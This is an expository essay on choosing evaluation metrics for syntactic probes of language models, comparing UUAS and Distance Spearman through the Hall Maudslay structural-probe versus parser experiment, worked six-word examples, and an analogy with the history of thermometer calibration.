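# Choosing and justifying metrics for probing language models

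## What a probe is and how its output is scored

Probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network holds in its internal states. A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict words from their context. It processes a sentence in successive stages called layers, and at each layer it computes a vector for every word, which is a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. These vectors are the model's *representations*. The smaller version of BERT, a Google model that appears throughout this literature, has 12 layers and computes 768 numbers per word at each one. BERT is not given parse trees during training, but its vectors might still contain something like them, and looking at the numbers is not enough to tell whether they do.

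A *probe* is a second, much smaller model that tries to read such a structure out. Researchers leave the language model fixed, run annotated sentences through it, collect the representations from one layer and train the probe to predict the annotation from them. They then score the probe on sentences that they held back from its training. In the simplest case, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in their survey of interpretability research, the probe is linear:

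$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

Here $h$ is the representation, $W$ and $b$ are numbers the probe learns, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction, such as a probability for each part of speech. Accurate predictions mean the property is decodable from the representation.

Most researchers keep their probes simple because a large enough probe with enough training data could learn almost any task by itself, and we could then learn nothing about the language model from its success. Control tasks, whose arbitrary labels a probe can only memorise, are one check on this. Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) write in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* that a probe should expose what is already there and not "dig" for it. In practice this has meant giving probes few parameters. Pimentel and colleagues argue instead, as Belinkov reports in the critical review *Probing Classifiers*, that the most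 complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information a representation holds. The two camps are partly answering different questions, since information can be present in a vector and still be hard to extract.

### Five choices behind one number

A probing score depends on the probe and its data as well as on the language model. For syntax, it helps to separate five choices: the property, the annotation scheme, the probe, the loss and the metric. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) looked for one property in a model's vectors, the whole parse of a sentence. Their annotation scheme, the conventions that determine which word depends on which, was Stanford Dependencies, and their sentences came from the *Wall Street Journal* part of the Penn Treebank, a parsed corpus of English. Their probe was a single matrix. They trained it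 to minimize a loss, the gap between distances in the vectors and distances in the parse, and judged the trained probe by two metrics, UUAS and DSpr.

The annotation scheme is the easiest of these to overlook, because it comes with the dataset. In *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) trained structural probes on two schemes, Universal Dependencies (UD) and a surface-oriented alternative, SUD. In *the dog has chased the cat from the room*, UD links *chased* directly to *room*, while SUD links *chased* to *from* and *from* to *room*. They scored the probes by the percentage of words attached to the right head. With the language model and probing method unchanged, the probes on BERT scored about 3 points higher with UD than with SUD at layer 7, and 4 points higher on a weighted average of the layers, averaged over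 13 languages. In some layers, the Basque and Turkish probes scored higher with SUD. Full parsers, which may adjust BERT itself, did about equally well on both schemes (89.9 against 89.6), so SUD does not seem to be simply harder to learn.

Researchers usually train a probe on one quantity, the loss, and judge it by another, the metric. The two are easy to confuse because both compare a prediction with the annotation. Hall Maudslay and colleagues trained the same matrix with two losses, and in most cases the probe that scored higher on UUAS scored lower on DSpr.

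### From a sentence to distances and back

In a *dependency tree*, every word except the root depends on exactly one other word. In *The chef who ran slept*, the main verb *slept* is the root, and its subject, *chef*, depends on it. *The* depends on *chef*, and so does *ran*, because the relative clause modifies *chef*. *Who* depends on *ran*. If we ignore direction, the tree has four links: The–chef, chef–ran, who–ran and chef–slept.

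The *syntactic distance* between two words is the number of links on the path between them. *Chef* and *slept* are at distance 1 although two words stand between them, while the neighbours *ran* and *slept* are at distance 2. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, the blog post that accompanied the structural probe, gives a longer example: *The chef who went to the store was out of food*. Here *was* is at distance 1 from *chef* but at distance 4 from *store*, the word right beside it. The chef is the one out of food, and a model that relied on adjacency would get this wrong.

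The structural probe tries to reproduce these distances in the vectors. It multiplies each word's representation by a matrix $B$ and takes the squared straight-line distance between the results. Training chooses $B$ to minimise

$$\sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2} \sum_{i,j} \Big|\, d_T(w_i, w_j) - \lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2 \,\Big|$$

where $d_T$ is the syntactic distance, $h_i$ is the representation of word $i$, and the division by the squared length of sentence $s$ stops long sentences from dominating. Hewitt and Manning squared the distance because it worked better in practice. There is a geometrical reason too. If every link in the tree had its own direction, one unit long and at right angles to all the others, two words three links apart would stand $\sqrt{3}$ apart in a straight line, and the squared distance would be exactly 3. The matrix can be small: results stopped improving once it mapped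 the vectors into a space of 64 or 128 dimensions.

The table below shows a trained probe's predictions for the short sentence, invented for illustration. Each cell gives the true distance, then the predicted distance.

| | chef | who | ran | slept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The** | 1 / 0.8 | 3 / 2.6 | 2 / 2.1 | 2 / 2.3 |
| **chef** | | 2 / 1.7 | 1 / 1.2 | 1 / 1.5 |
| **who** | | | 1 / 0.9 | 3 / 2.8 |
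| **ran** | | | | 2 / 1.4 |

Given the true distances, researchers can recover the tree by linking every pair of words at distance 1. Predicted distances are rarely exactly 1, so they instead compute the *minimum spanning tree*, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total predicted distance. Prim's algorithm builds this tree one word at a time, each time adding the word closest to any word already in the tree. Starting from *The*, it adds *chef* (0.8 from *The*), then *ran* (1.2 from *chef*), then *who* (0.9 from *ran*). The last word, *slept*, is 1.4 from *ran* and 1.5 from *chef*, so the algorithm attaches it to *ran*, which is the wrong word.

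Converting a tree back into distances is even simpler, because any two words in a tree have only one path between them. The distance is the number of links on that path, and the Floyd–Warshall algorithm computes it for all pairs at once. Hall Maudslay and colleagues give a short proof that trees and syntactic distances correspond one to one, and they add that the *order* of the distances is enough to recover the tree. The choice between scoring the tree and scoring the distances therefore matters only when predictions are imperfect. In the example, the single wrong link changes four of the ten distances, all those that involve *slept*.

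### UUAS and DSpr

The *undirected unlabelled attachment score*, UUAS, is the share of true links that the predicted tree contains. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, write it for a whole corpus as

$$\mathrm{UUAS} = \frac{\sum_s |E_s \cap \hat{E}_s|}{\sum_s |E_s|}$$

with $E_s$ for the true links of sentence $s$ and $\hat{E}_s$ for the predicted ones. The example scores 3 out of 4, or 75%. "Undirected" means that the score disregards which of two linked words depends on the other, and "unlabelled" that it disregards whether the link marks a subject, an object or something else. Since this version pools the links of the whole corpus, a sentence of 40 words counts for 39 links and a sentence of ten words for nine.

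*Distance Spearman*, DSpr, starts from the predicted distances and needs no tree. Spearman's correlation replaces two lists of values with their ranks and measures how well the ranks agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Hewitt and Manning computed it separately for each word, averaged over all sentences of the same length, and then averaged over the lengths from 5 to 50 words:

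$$\mathrm{DSpr} = \frac{1}{46} \sum_{n=5}^{50} \frac{1}{|S_n|} \sum_{s \in S_n} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho_{s,i}$$

Here $S_n$ is the set of test sentences with $n$ words, and $\rho_{s,i}$ is the correlation between the true and the predicted distances from word $i$ to the other words of its sentence. The range of lengths is meant to leave out sentences that are too simple or too rare. Each length has the same weight, however many sentences have it, unlike in the pooling used for UUAS.

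These details of averaging affect the score. In the example, the word-by-word correlations run from 0.63 for *slept* to 0.95 for *The* and *who*, and their mean is 0.84. Correlating all ten pairs at once would give 0.88 from the same predictions, and "rank correlation between predicted and true distances" could describe either method. The correlation for *The* is only 0.95 even though the probe put no word in the wrong order there. This is because syntactic distances are whole numbers with many ties, the predictions have none, and Spearman's correlation is below 1 whenever only one of the two lists has ties.

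UUAS is unaffected by predictions for pairs without a link, unless a low prediction pushes a true link out of the tree, as happened with *ran* and *slept*. If the probe had put *who* and *slept* at 280 instead of 2.8, UUAS would still be 75%. DSpr covers all pairs but depends only on the order of their distances. Multiplying every prediction by ten would leave DSpr unchanged, and UUAS too, because the spanning tree also depends only on order. It would greatly increase the loss, though, so the structural probe is trained on a quantity that depends on the size of the distances but scored with two metrics that don't.

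On real data, the two scores often rise and fall together, but not always. In Hewitt and Manning's results for the larger version of BERT, layer 15 has the higher UUAS (82.5 against 81.7), while layer 16 has the higher DSpr (0.87 against 0.86). Differences this small may mean nothing, but which layer appears to represent syntax best depends on the score used.

The probing literature uses "metric" both for a score and, as in mathematics, for a function that assigns a distance to every pair of points. Hewitt and Manning call the path length in the tree a "distance metric" and, two pages later, have a heading on "evaluation metrics". A claim that a study "finds a metric that encodes syntax" is about the matrix $B$, not about UUAS or DSpr. Calling the rule that assigns distances a *distance function* and keeping *metric* for the score avoids confusion.

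### Encoded and used

A high score on a metric everyone accepts shows only that a probe can read the structure out of the vectors, which means the information is *encoded*. It doesn't show whether the language model *uses* that information when it predicts words. Belinkov attributes this gap to how probing studies work, since researchers train the probe after the model, and the model's own task plays no part in training the probe. Barez and colleagues add that a representation can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

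Testing whether a model uses the information a probe finds requires changing the representation and observing how the model's behavior changes. Belinkov reports mixed evidence from such experiments. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for subject–verb agreement to adjust a model's internal states, and the model did better on sentences designed to test agreement, which suggests that the probe had found something the model relies on. Elazar and colleagues trained linear probes for properties such as part of speech, removed what the probes had found from the representations, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. A high probe score did not necessarily go with a large drop in word prediction. Barez and colleagues caution that even if the model's behavior stayed the same, this would not prove that the information was unused, because the same information may exist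 elsewhere in the network.

A representation can be "used" in more than one sense. In *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, Chen and Chin (2026) distinguish between a representation that affects later representations when changed and one that the model's behaviour relies on. They tested for the first and left the second open. They also cite *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025), which compared 32 models and found that the accuracy of structural probes did not predict how well a model tells acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones.

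The score alone is not enough to support even the modest claim that the structure is encoded. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) argues that a probe score of 0.6 has no fixed meaning until one knows how much a simple baseline predicts and the highest score the data could support. The score might also have been different with another annotation scheme, loss or averaging method. None of these is a property of BERT, so a researcher needs a justification for reading the score as a fact about the model.

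## An experiment in which two metrics gave opposite answers

In 2020, Hall Maudslay and colleagues trained two probes on the same vectors from the same language model. Each probe was a single matrix, and the difference between them was the loss. One, a simple parser, had the higher UUAS in most of the languages they tried, while the other, the structural probe, had the higher DSpr in all of them. The language model is now old, but its age has little to do with the reversal, and six words and some arithmetic are enough to reproduce it.

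### The structural probe

The structural probe learns only the matrix $B$, which should make squared distances between vectors match syntactic distances, and the same $B$ must work for every sentence in the corpus. Hewitt and Manning were therefore testing whether a single way of measuring distance in the model's vector space gives the parse of any sentence. Their reviewers pointed out that a probe could instead predict which word each word depends on, as many parsers do. Hewitt and Manning agreed that other probes would parse better, but said they wanted to test the stricter notion, in which the distance between every pair of words is a property of the space as a whole. They also saw a practical advantage in using distances, because linguists disagree about some dependencies, such as whether the preposition or the noun is the head of a prepositional phrase, and the overall pattern of distances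 stays roughly the same either way.

The distance between two words doesn't show which is higher in the tree, so Hewitt and Manning trained a separate matrix to predict each word's depth. Hall Maudslay and colleagues used only distances.

In the invented predictions for *The chef who ran slept*, the ten gaps between true and predicted distances add up to a loss of 2.9, before division by the squared sentence length. Every pair of words contributes, including pairs with no link between them, such as *The* and *who*. The largest gap is 0.6, for *ran* and *slept*, and the next largest is 0.5, for *chef* and *slept*.

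*Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif and colleagues, 2019) gives the geometrical reason for squaring the distance. It proves that any tree can be arranged so that each link has its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, and that a tree of $n$ words needs at most $n-1$ dimensions.

Plain distance does not work in general, and the short sentence is a counterexample. *Chef* has links to *The*, *ran* and *slept*, which are all at distance 2 from each other. For plain distances to match, *chef* would have to lie exactly halfway between *The* and *ran*, and also between *The* and *slept*. That would put *ran* and *slept* on the same spot, at distance 0 instead of 2.

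In practice, embeddings only approximate the ideal arrangement. When Coenen and colleagues applied Hewitt and Manning's matrix to the larger BERT, the average squared length of a link ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5, depending on the grammatical relation. A perfect fit would give 1 for every relation. Two words that are linked in the true tree can therefore appear further apart than two that aren't, so the predicted tree can be wrong even where most distances are about right.

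### A parser with the same kind of matrix

Hall Maudslay and colleagues could not see why a probe should need a loss of its own when parsing research already had several. They took one from a structured perceptron parser, a method that McDonald and colleagues had introduced in 2005, and used it to train the same kind of matrix. For one sentence with true tree $t$, and with $d_B$ for the predicted distance between two words, the loss is

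$$\ell = \sum_{(i,j) \in t} d_B(w_i, w_j) \;-\; \min_{t'} \sum_{(i,j) \in t'} d_B(w_i, w_j)$$

where $t'$ ranges over all trees that connect the words. The first sum is the total length of the true tree, measured with the current distances. The second is the total length of the shortest tree, which Prim's algorithm finds. No tree can be shorter than the shortest one, so the loss is never negative, and it is zero when the true tree is itself a shortest tree.

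In the short sentence, the true links have predicted lengths of 0.8, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.5, which add up to 4.4. The shortest tree attaches *slept* to *ran* at 1.4 instead of to *chef* at 1.5, so its total is 4.3 and the loss is 0.1. The three links that the trees share cancel out, so the next training step should only shrink the distance between *chef* and *slept* and increase the distance between *ran* and *slept*. The other eight distances don't affect the loss at this point, so it would be the same if *the* and *who* were 26 apart instead of 2.6.

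A matrix that puts every linked pair close together and every other pair somewhat further apart therefore has a loss of zero. Hall Maudslay and colleagues describe this as marking each pair as "near" or "far" and leaving the rest to Prim's algorithm. The structural probe's loss, by contrast, reaches zero only if the matrix gets every distance right, whether it is 2 or 7.

One of their reviewers objected that the parser's loss builds the tree into the training, so one can no longer ask whether the probe found trees on its own. They replied that the structural probe learns from the same trees, converted into tables of distances. That seems right about the training data, but success would still mean something different for each probe. A matrix with a perfect parser loss may still give quite wrong distances for words far apart in the tree, and those distances were part of Hewitt and Manning's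 claim.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues also reasoned that a new loss does not make a probe more complex, since in this literature "simple" mostly means having few parameters. If so, neither probe could have outperformed the other just by having more parameters.

### Nine languages

The language model was multilingual BERT, which Google trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. It has 110 million parameters and 12 layers, each of which represents a word with 768 numbers. Hall Maudslay and colleagues used only the last layer. They chose English and eight languages of varied types: Arabic, Basque, Czech, Finnish, Japanese, Korean, Tamil and Turkish. The Wikipedias in these languages range from about 125,000 articles in Tamil to nearly 6 million in English.

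For each language, they took the largest treebank in version 2.4 of Universal Dependencies. They dropped one-word sentences and sentences of more than 50 words, cut the larger treebanks to 12,000 sentences, and used 80% of the data for training, 10% for development and 10% for testing. BERT splits rare words into pieces, so they averaged the vectors of the pieces to get one vector per word. They call this method naive and say it is likely to lower the scores of both probes.

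They tried random settings of the learning rate, the dropout rate (how much of the input the training randomly ignores) and the rank of the matrix, which limits the number of dimensions it can use. They kept the settings with the lowest loss on the development sentences. The structural probe and the parser may therefore have ended up with matrices of different rank in the same language, even though both searches covered the same range. Development loss is also a slightly odd criterion for the parser, because halving all distances would halve its loss without changing any tree, so using it could have reduced the parser's accuracy.

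The parser still had the higher UUAS in seven of the nine languages, often by a wide margin (11.1 points in English), but the structural probe had the higher DSpr in all nine.

The parser's DSpr was especially low in Japanese and Arabic. This surprised Hall Maudslay and colleagues, because among the nine languages only English had a larger Wikipedia than these two. They suspected sentence length, since the Japanese and Arabic treebanks have longer sentences on average. This is plausible because a sentence of $n$ words has $n-1$ links among $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the share of pairs with a link is $2/n$, which is one in five for 10 words and one in twenty for 40. DSpr therefore depends more, in longer sentences, on distances that have little effect on the parser's training.

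The UUAS results alone suggest that the last layer of multilingual BERT holds considerably more syntax than the structural probe recovers. That inference has some merit. Training the structural probe could in principle have produced any matrix that the parser learned, so a linear map could recover the extra links, and the probe's UUAS understated what was available. The DSpr results support the same kind of argument about distances that the parser missed.

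The experiment covers only one model and one layer, the last, and Hall Maudslay and colleagues report no margins of error. They warn that their numbers are not comparable with those of Hewitt and Manning, who used English newspaper text, a different annotation scheme and the best layers. Syntax is probably not easiest to read in the last layer, since attachment scores in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* typically peaked in the middle layers. These limits don't much affect the comparison between the two probes, because both worked under the same conditions, but the size of the gaps could well be different under other conditions.

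### Recomputing the distances from the tree

Hall Maudslay and colleagues suspected that the parser's distances looked poor because it had been trained only to predict a good tree. For a third evaluation, they converted each probe's predicted distances into a tree, converted that tree back into distances, and computed DSpr from those, so the raw predictions affected the score only through the tree.

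Recomputing DSpr from each method's trees almost eliminated the structural probe's lead. Averaged over the nine languages, the recomputed scores differed by only 0.0006, in the parser's favour. The gap also nearly closed in Japanese and Arabic, where the parser had done worst. The parser's trees implied distances about as good as those from the structural probe's trees, so most of the parser's deficit in the raw scores had come from the form of its output.

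The parser's trees did not produce clearly better distances, which is puzzling because the parser found many more of the true links. Hall Maudslay and colleagues explain that whenever a tree is imperfect, converting it into distances makes the parser's errors pronounced. They do not report where in the sentences those errors occurred. They still took the result as a tentative reason to prefer UUAS, since good distances seemed easier to get from a good tree than the other way round, and they asked anyone who proposes a new metric to show why it is worthwhile.

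### The reversal in six words

A small example shows how all of this can happen without a language model. In a six-word sentence whose dependency tree is a chain, word 1 is linked to word 2, word 2 to word 3, and so on up to word 6. Of the 15 pairs of words, five are at distance 1, four at distance 2, three at distance 3, two at distance 4 and one at distance 5.

Predictor P gives 1 for each of the five linked pairs and 1.5 for each of the other ten. Predictor Q gives the exact distance for every pair except words 3 and 4, for which it gives 2.5 instead of 1. Both sets of numbers are possible squared distances between six points in space, so a structural probe could in principle produce either.

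P's shortest tree is the true chain, so P's UUAS is 100%. Q's shortest tree correctly links words 1–2–3 and 4–5–6 but joins the two halves in the wrong place. The correct link, 3–4, has length 2.5, while 2–4 and 3–5 each have length 2, so Prim's algorithm picks one of those. Four of the five links are correct, so Q's UUAS is 80%.

The correlation here ranks all 15 pairs at once, a simplification of DSpr, which averages over words and sentence lengths. P never puts two pairs in the wrong order, but it has only two values where the truth has five, and the ties lower its Spearman correlation to 0.85. Q has one pair badly out of place and the other 14 exactly right, and its correlation is 0.92.

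| | Predictor P | Predictor Q |
|---|---|---|
| UUAS | 100% | 80% |
| Correlation of the predicted distances | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Correlation after recomputing from the tree | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Structural probe's loss (sum of gaps) | 15 | 1.5 |
| Parser's loss | 0 | 0.5 |

The third row repeats Hall Maudslay and colleagues' recomputation. P's tree is perfect, so its correlation rises to 1.00. Q had only one wrong distance before the recomputation, but its correlation falls to 0.81 because its one wrong link changes the distance between every word in the first half and every word in the second, nine of the 15 pairs. Recomputing distances from the tree thus helps a predictor with good links and crude distances, but it can harm one with good distances if a single link is wrong.

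The last two rows explain the 2020 probe results. P is the "near" and "far" solution, and its parser loss is zero, but its structural-probe loss is ten times as large as Q's. Training with the parser's loss would lead to a solution closer to P, and training with the structural probe's loss would lead to one closer to Q. The parser would then score higher on UUAS, and the structural probe would score higher on DSpr. Each probe did better on the metric closest to its loss, and Hall Maudslay and colleagues say that, seen this way, their results are "not surprising in the least".

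The gap between P and Q also depends on the averaging method. Computing the correlation for each word and then taking the mean, as Hewitt and Manning did within a sentence, gives P 0.84 and Q 0.85, so Q still ranks higher, but barely. Q's correlation is now perfect for four of the six words and falls to 0.54 for words 3 and 4, so its single error weighs more heavily than before. Hall Maudslay and colleagues define DSpr only as the correlation between predicted and true distances and do not say how they averaged it, so anyone repeating their experiment would have to decide how to average it.

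The chain may also explain the puzzle about the parser's trees. Suppose a tree is correct except that it attaches word 6 to word 4 instead of word 5. UUAS is again 80%, but this error changes only five distances, and the correlation is 0.88 instead of 0.81. A wrong link near the middle of a tree distorts the distances more than one at the edge. A parser that made fewer but more central mistakes could therefore score clearly higher on UUAS and the same on recomputed DSpr, though it is a guess whether this happened in 2020.

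### What came after

White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, followed the 2020 design in six of the nine languages and got a similar split by another route. They kept Hewitt and Manning's loss, apart from added terms that restrain the matrix, and changed the distance function. Their most successful version used a radial-basis function, or RBF, which turns the straight-line distance after the map into

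$$d_{\mathrm{RBF}}^2 = 2 - 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert B h_i - B h_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

with $\sigma$ setting how quickly it levels off. The number of parameters in the matrix stays the same. White and colleagues compared it with the ordinary linear probe:

| | UUAS, linear | UUAS, RBF | DSpr, linear | DSpr, RBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 58.39 | 60.99 | 0.6737 | 0.6937 |
| English | 57.96 | 62.77 | 0.7382 | 0.7213 |
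| Finnish | 59.90 | 63.08 | 0.7560 | 0.7382 |
| Korean | 68.63 | 71.87 | 0.7026 | 0.6918 |
| Tamil | 48.52 | 56.96 | 0.5116 | 0.5379 |
| Turkish | 58.87 | 61.67 | 0.6784 | 0.6841 |

The RBF probe scored higher than the linear probe on UUAS in all six languages, and the differences were statistically significant. On DSpr, it scored lower in English, Finnish and Korean. White and colleagues also tried two other functions, and with these included, the RBF probe had the best DSpr only in Basque and Turkish.

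The formula explains much of this. It caps the squared distance between two words at 2, while real syntactic distances go well beyond that. A pair also influences training less as its words move apart, so the probe mostly learns about close neighbours. White and colleagues offer this as a partial explanation, and it resembles the earlier distinction between "near" and "far". Matching the loss to the metric is therefore not enough, because two probes with essentially the same loss can still rank in opposite orders on UUAS and DSpr if one of the distance functions cannot produce large values.

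Their main conclusion was that the gain in UUAS suggests BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic information non-linearly. They also pointed out that the RBF formula resembles the attention mechanism, which BERT uses to pass information between words. If they had used only DSpr, the Finnish and Korean results would have given them no reason to draw this conclusion, because the linear probe scored higher than all three non-linear probes in those two languages.

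In the same year, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, used the structural probe and the perceptron parser again, on the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. They tested both probes on sentences in which many words had been replaced with invented ones like those in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". This time they scored the parser only on UUAS and the structural probe only on DSpr, because the two "optimise for different metrics". All the probes did worse on the nonsense sentences, and they found the effect most pronounced for the parser, whose UUAS fell by 15.4 points on average. Using a different metric for each probe is a reasonable way to give each its best chance, but it makes it impossible to tell how much of the difference between them comes from the parser and how much from UUAS.

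Nobody appears to have repeated the crossed comparison on a language model from 2025 or 2026. The closest study is *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, which covers 32 models of up to 8 billion parameters. It trained a structural probe and a head-word probe, which also learns a linear map. The head-word probe's loss rewards identifying the one word that each word depends on, so it concerns links rather than distances, much like the parser's loss. The study scored both probes by attachment, using UUAS for the structural probe and a version that also requires the right direction for the head-word probe. The two sets of scores correlated well, and the head-word probe's were generally higher despite the stricter metric. This fits the 2020 pattern, but it is weak evidence because the head-word probe also had to place punctuation marks, which the UUAS calculation left out, and because the study reports no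 DSpr for either probe.

Other recent work uses only Hewitt and Manning's loss. Vigneaux and colleagues trained structural probes on five models, including BERT, GPT-2 and ModernBERT, and scored the probes by UUAS and by the share of links recovered for each grammatical relation. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the structural probe with an extension, the Polar Probe, which also predicts the direction and type of each link. Chen and Chin used the structural probe on 13 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, including Gemma-3 and Qwen3, and studied the predicted distances themselves.

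The reversal would probably turn up in these models too, since the explanation depends on the two losses and the two metrics, not on any property of BERT. Its size is unknown. If a newer model's vectors reproduced the syntactic distances almost perfectly, both probes could do well on both metrics and the disagreement would shrink. Testing this should take little computing time, since Chen and Chin trained and evaluated their probes at every layer of all 13 models in under two hours on a single graphics processor.

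## Who has to justify a metric, and when

In the 2020 experiment, each probe did better on the metric closest to its own loss, so the scores could not show which metric to trust. Hall Maudslay and colleagues concluded that anyone who proposes a new metric has to show why it is worth using. Hewitt and Manning, who introduced DSpr, had instead defended their approach by pointing to the claim they wanted to test. A group working from information theory would replace such scores with a single quantity. The history of the thermometer suggests that nobody can fully justify a measure before using it.

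### Metric first

Hall Maudslay and colleagues argue that a probe designer's main question is which metric best captures the structure that researchers believe a representation has. With a well-motivated metric, the designer can then build a light probe to test whether a particular model has that structure. The metric comes first because readers can't interpret a score from an unfamiliar one. If a researcher invents DSpr, applies it to BERT and gets 0.87, readers can't tell whether 0.87 is a fact about BERT or a value that DSpr gives to almost anything.

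Whoever proposes a new metric therefore has to "articulate and demonstrate" its worth, and has to study what the metric responds to separately from studying any model. Hall Maudslay and colleagues applied this to their own results. The parser found more syntax in BERT than the structural probe did, and they used that to argue for the parser as a tool, without crediting BERT for the difference.

"A Tale of a Probe and a Parser" tentatively recommends traditional metrics, which for syntax means UUAS, until someone makes a convincing case for an alternative. One reason is that parsing researchers have described UUAS well and understand it. Another is that UUAS clearly favoured the parser over the structural probe, while DSpr recomputed from the trees hardly distinguished the two. The second reason is weak, because separating two probes is a virtue in a metric only if they differ in the respect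 we care about, and the original question was which respect that is.

### Hypothesis first

Hewitt and Manning started from the "extremely strict notion" that the vector space encodes the syntactic distance between every pair of words. UUAS alone can't test that claim, since Predictor P from the six-word example would score 100%. Testing it requires a score that covers all pairs.

They also gave a reason why distances might matter to a language model. A verb is closer in the tree to its subject than to other nouns between them, which could help the model make the verb agree with the right noun. This gives the claim some linguistic content beyond geometry.

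According to a footnote in their paper, they developed their hypotheses while analysing ELMo, an older model with a different architecture, and then applied them to BERT without modification. This also helps their case, because the BERT results were closer to a real test than results from ELMo would have been.

Still, DSpr doesn't follow directly from the claim, because the claim is about the size of the distances and DSpr checks only their order.

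Hewitt and Manning also named no value of DSpr that would have made them give up the claim, and used baselines instead. When they passed ELMo's context-free word vectors through an untrained network layer, the probe reached a DSpr of 0.73, against 0.87 for the best layer of the larger BERT. Training clearly adds something, but the comparison does not settle whether 0.87 is enough to say that *all* pairs encode their distance. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that claims about a model's internals must be falsifiable, and they ask for clear criteria of success and failure when claims are meant to guide repairs. By that standard, Hewitt and Manning's test was rather vague, although their hypothesis was unusually clear.

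### One quantity for all cases

All five people behind the parser study also co-wrote a paper in the same year that takes a quite different approach. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue that probing should estimate mutual information, which is how much a representation reduces our uncertainty about a linguistic property. In their English data, a word's part of speech carries 3.61 bits of uncertainty. Their probe reduced this to 0.23 bits using BERT's vector for the word, and to 0.39 bits using a vector from fastText, which represents a word without its context. Bits work for any linguistic property, including parts of speech and dependency labels, so nobody has to invent a score for each new one.

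This would also remove the need to choose between UUAS and DSpr. Mutual information stays the same when we rewrite the target without losing information, and a tree and its table of distances can each be recovered from the other. A representation therefore holds exactly as much information about one as about the other. Pimentel and colleagues considered only labels for words and pairs of words, but the argument also applies to whole trees.

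BERT almost certainly gives different sentences different vectors, so in principle one could recover a sentence from its vectors. Pimentel and colleagues prove that the vectors must then contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself, whatever BERT has learned. A perfect probe would do just as well on a well-encrypted copy of the sentence. They accept this, and write that perfect probes would teach us about language but nothing about representations.

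They suggest that most researchers want to know how *easily* a probe can extract the information. They call for a rigorous definition of ease but don't offer one. Any such definition has to limit the probe or its training data, and someone then has to justify that limit instead of the score.

### Joint refinement

Physicists faced a version of this problem with heat. NYU's *Inventing Temperature* lecture notes, on the 2004 book of that name by the historian and philosopher Hasok Chang, give readings from three thermometers, each marked 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water:

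| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Thermometers filled with different liquids give the same reading at the two fixed points because their makers marked them that way, but their readings differ everywhere in between. To decide which is right, one would have to know how each liquid expands as it gets hotter, and measuring that requires a thermometer. As Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* explains, choosing the right substance seemed to require the scale that the substance was supposed to provide.

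In 1772, Jean-André De Luc tested thermometers by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating what the temperature should be. At a calculated 40 degrees, on a scale where water boils at 80, the mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2. The mercury thermometer was the most accurate only if water needs the same amount of heat for each degree, an assumption John Dalton rejected in 1808.

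In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault found a test that needed much less theory, which was that thermometers of the same type should at least agree with one another. Mercury thermometers failed it at high temperatures. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, two mercury thermometers made with different glass read 360.5 and 354. Two air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340. Regnault had to assume little more than that an object has only one temperature at a time. He used mercury thermometers inside his apparatus, for a small correction where their errors hardly mattered.

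Chang calls this sort of progress epistemic iteration. The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'* (2023) summarises it as starting from an imperfect position and using what you learn to correct it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, scientists can't settle what temperature is separately from what counts as measuring it, but they can work on both questions together. Chang and Barwich (2015), in *Sensory Measurements*, argue that the same process applies to all measurement, including tests of people's sense of smell.

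Something like this has already happened with the structural probe. Hewitt and Manning squared their distances because it worked, and Coenen and colleagues explained why it should. White and colleagues then changed the distance function and concluded that BERT may encode part of its syntax non-linearly. The probe and the idea of what it measures changed together. On this view, a new metric has to improve on the last one in a specific way, but it doesn't need a complete justification when it is introduced.

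The comparison with thermometers has limits, though. Mercury and alcohol thermometers gave different readings but still ranked two objects the same way by temperature, whereas UUAS and DSpr can rank two probes differently. Regnault could also assume that temperature has one value in a given situation, but it's far from clear that "how much syntax BERT encodes" does. Links and long-range distances may be different properties, in which case neither metric is wrong. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* (2018) makes a similar distinction between temperature, whose meaning scientists could standardise, and quality of life, whose meaning they can't. Syntax may lie between the two, since UD and SUD assign different trees to the same sentence and linguists can defend both.

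The philosopher Mariam Thalos objects to the general picture. She argues that theorising about a quantity is justified only once we have established that it can be measured on a given scale, even if the theorising sometimes happens first. Her view is similar to putting the metric first.

### Should the proposer carry the burden?

Several arguments support placing the burden where Hall Maudslay and colleagues place it. The most obvious is that readers can't compare studies that use different scores. This is true, but it supports only a weaker rule, that anyone proposing a new metric should report the old one alongside it, as Hewitt and Manning did with UUAS and DSpr. Reporting both takes almost no extra work once the predictions exist. Sharing a metric also isn't enough to make results comparable, as the UUAS figures from 2019 and 2020 show.

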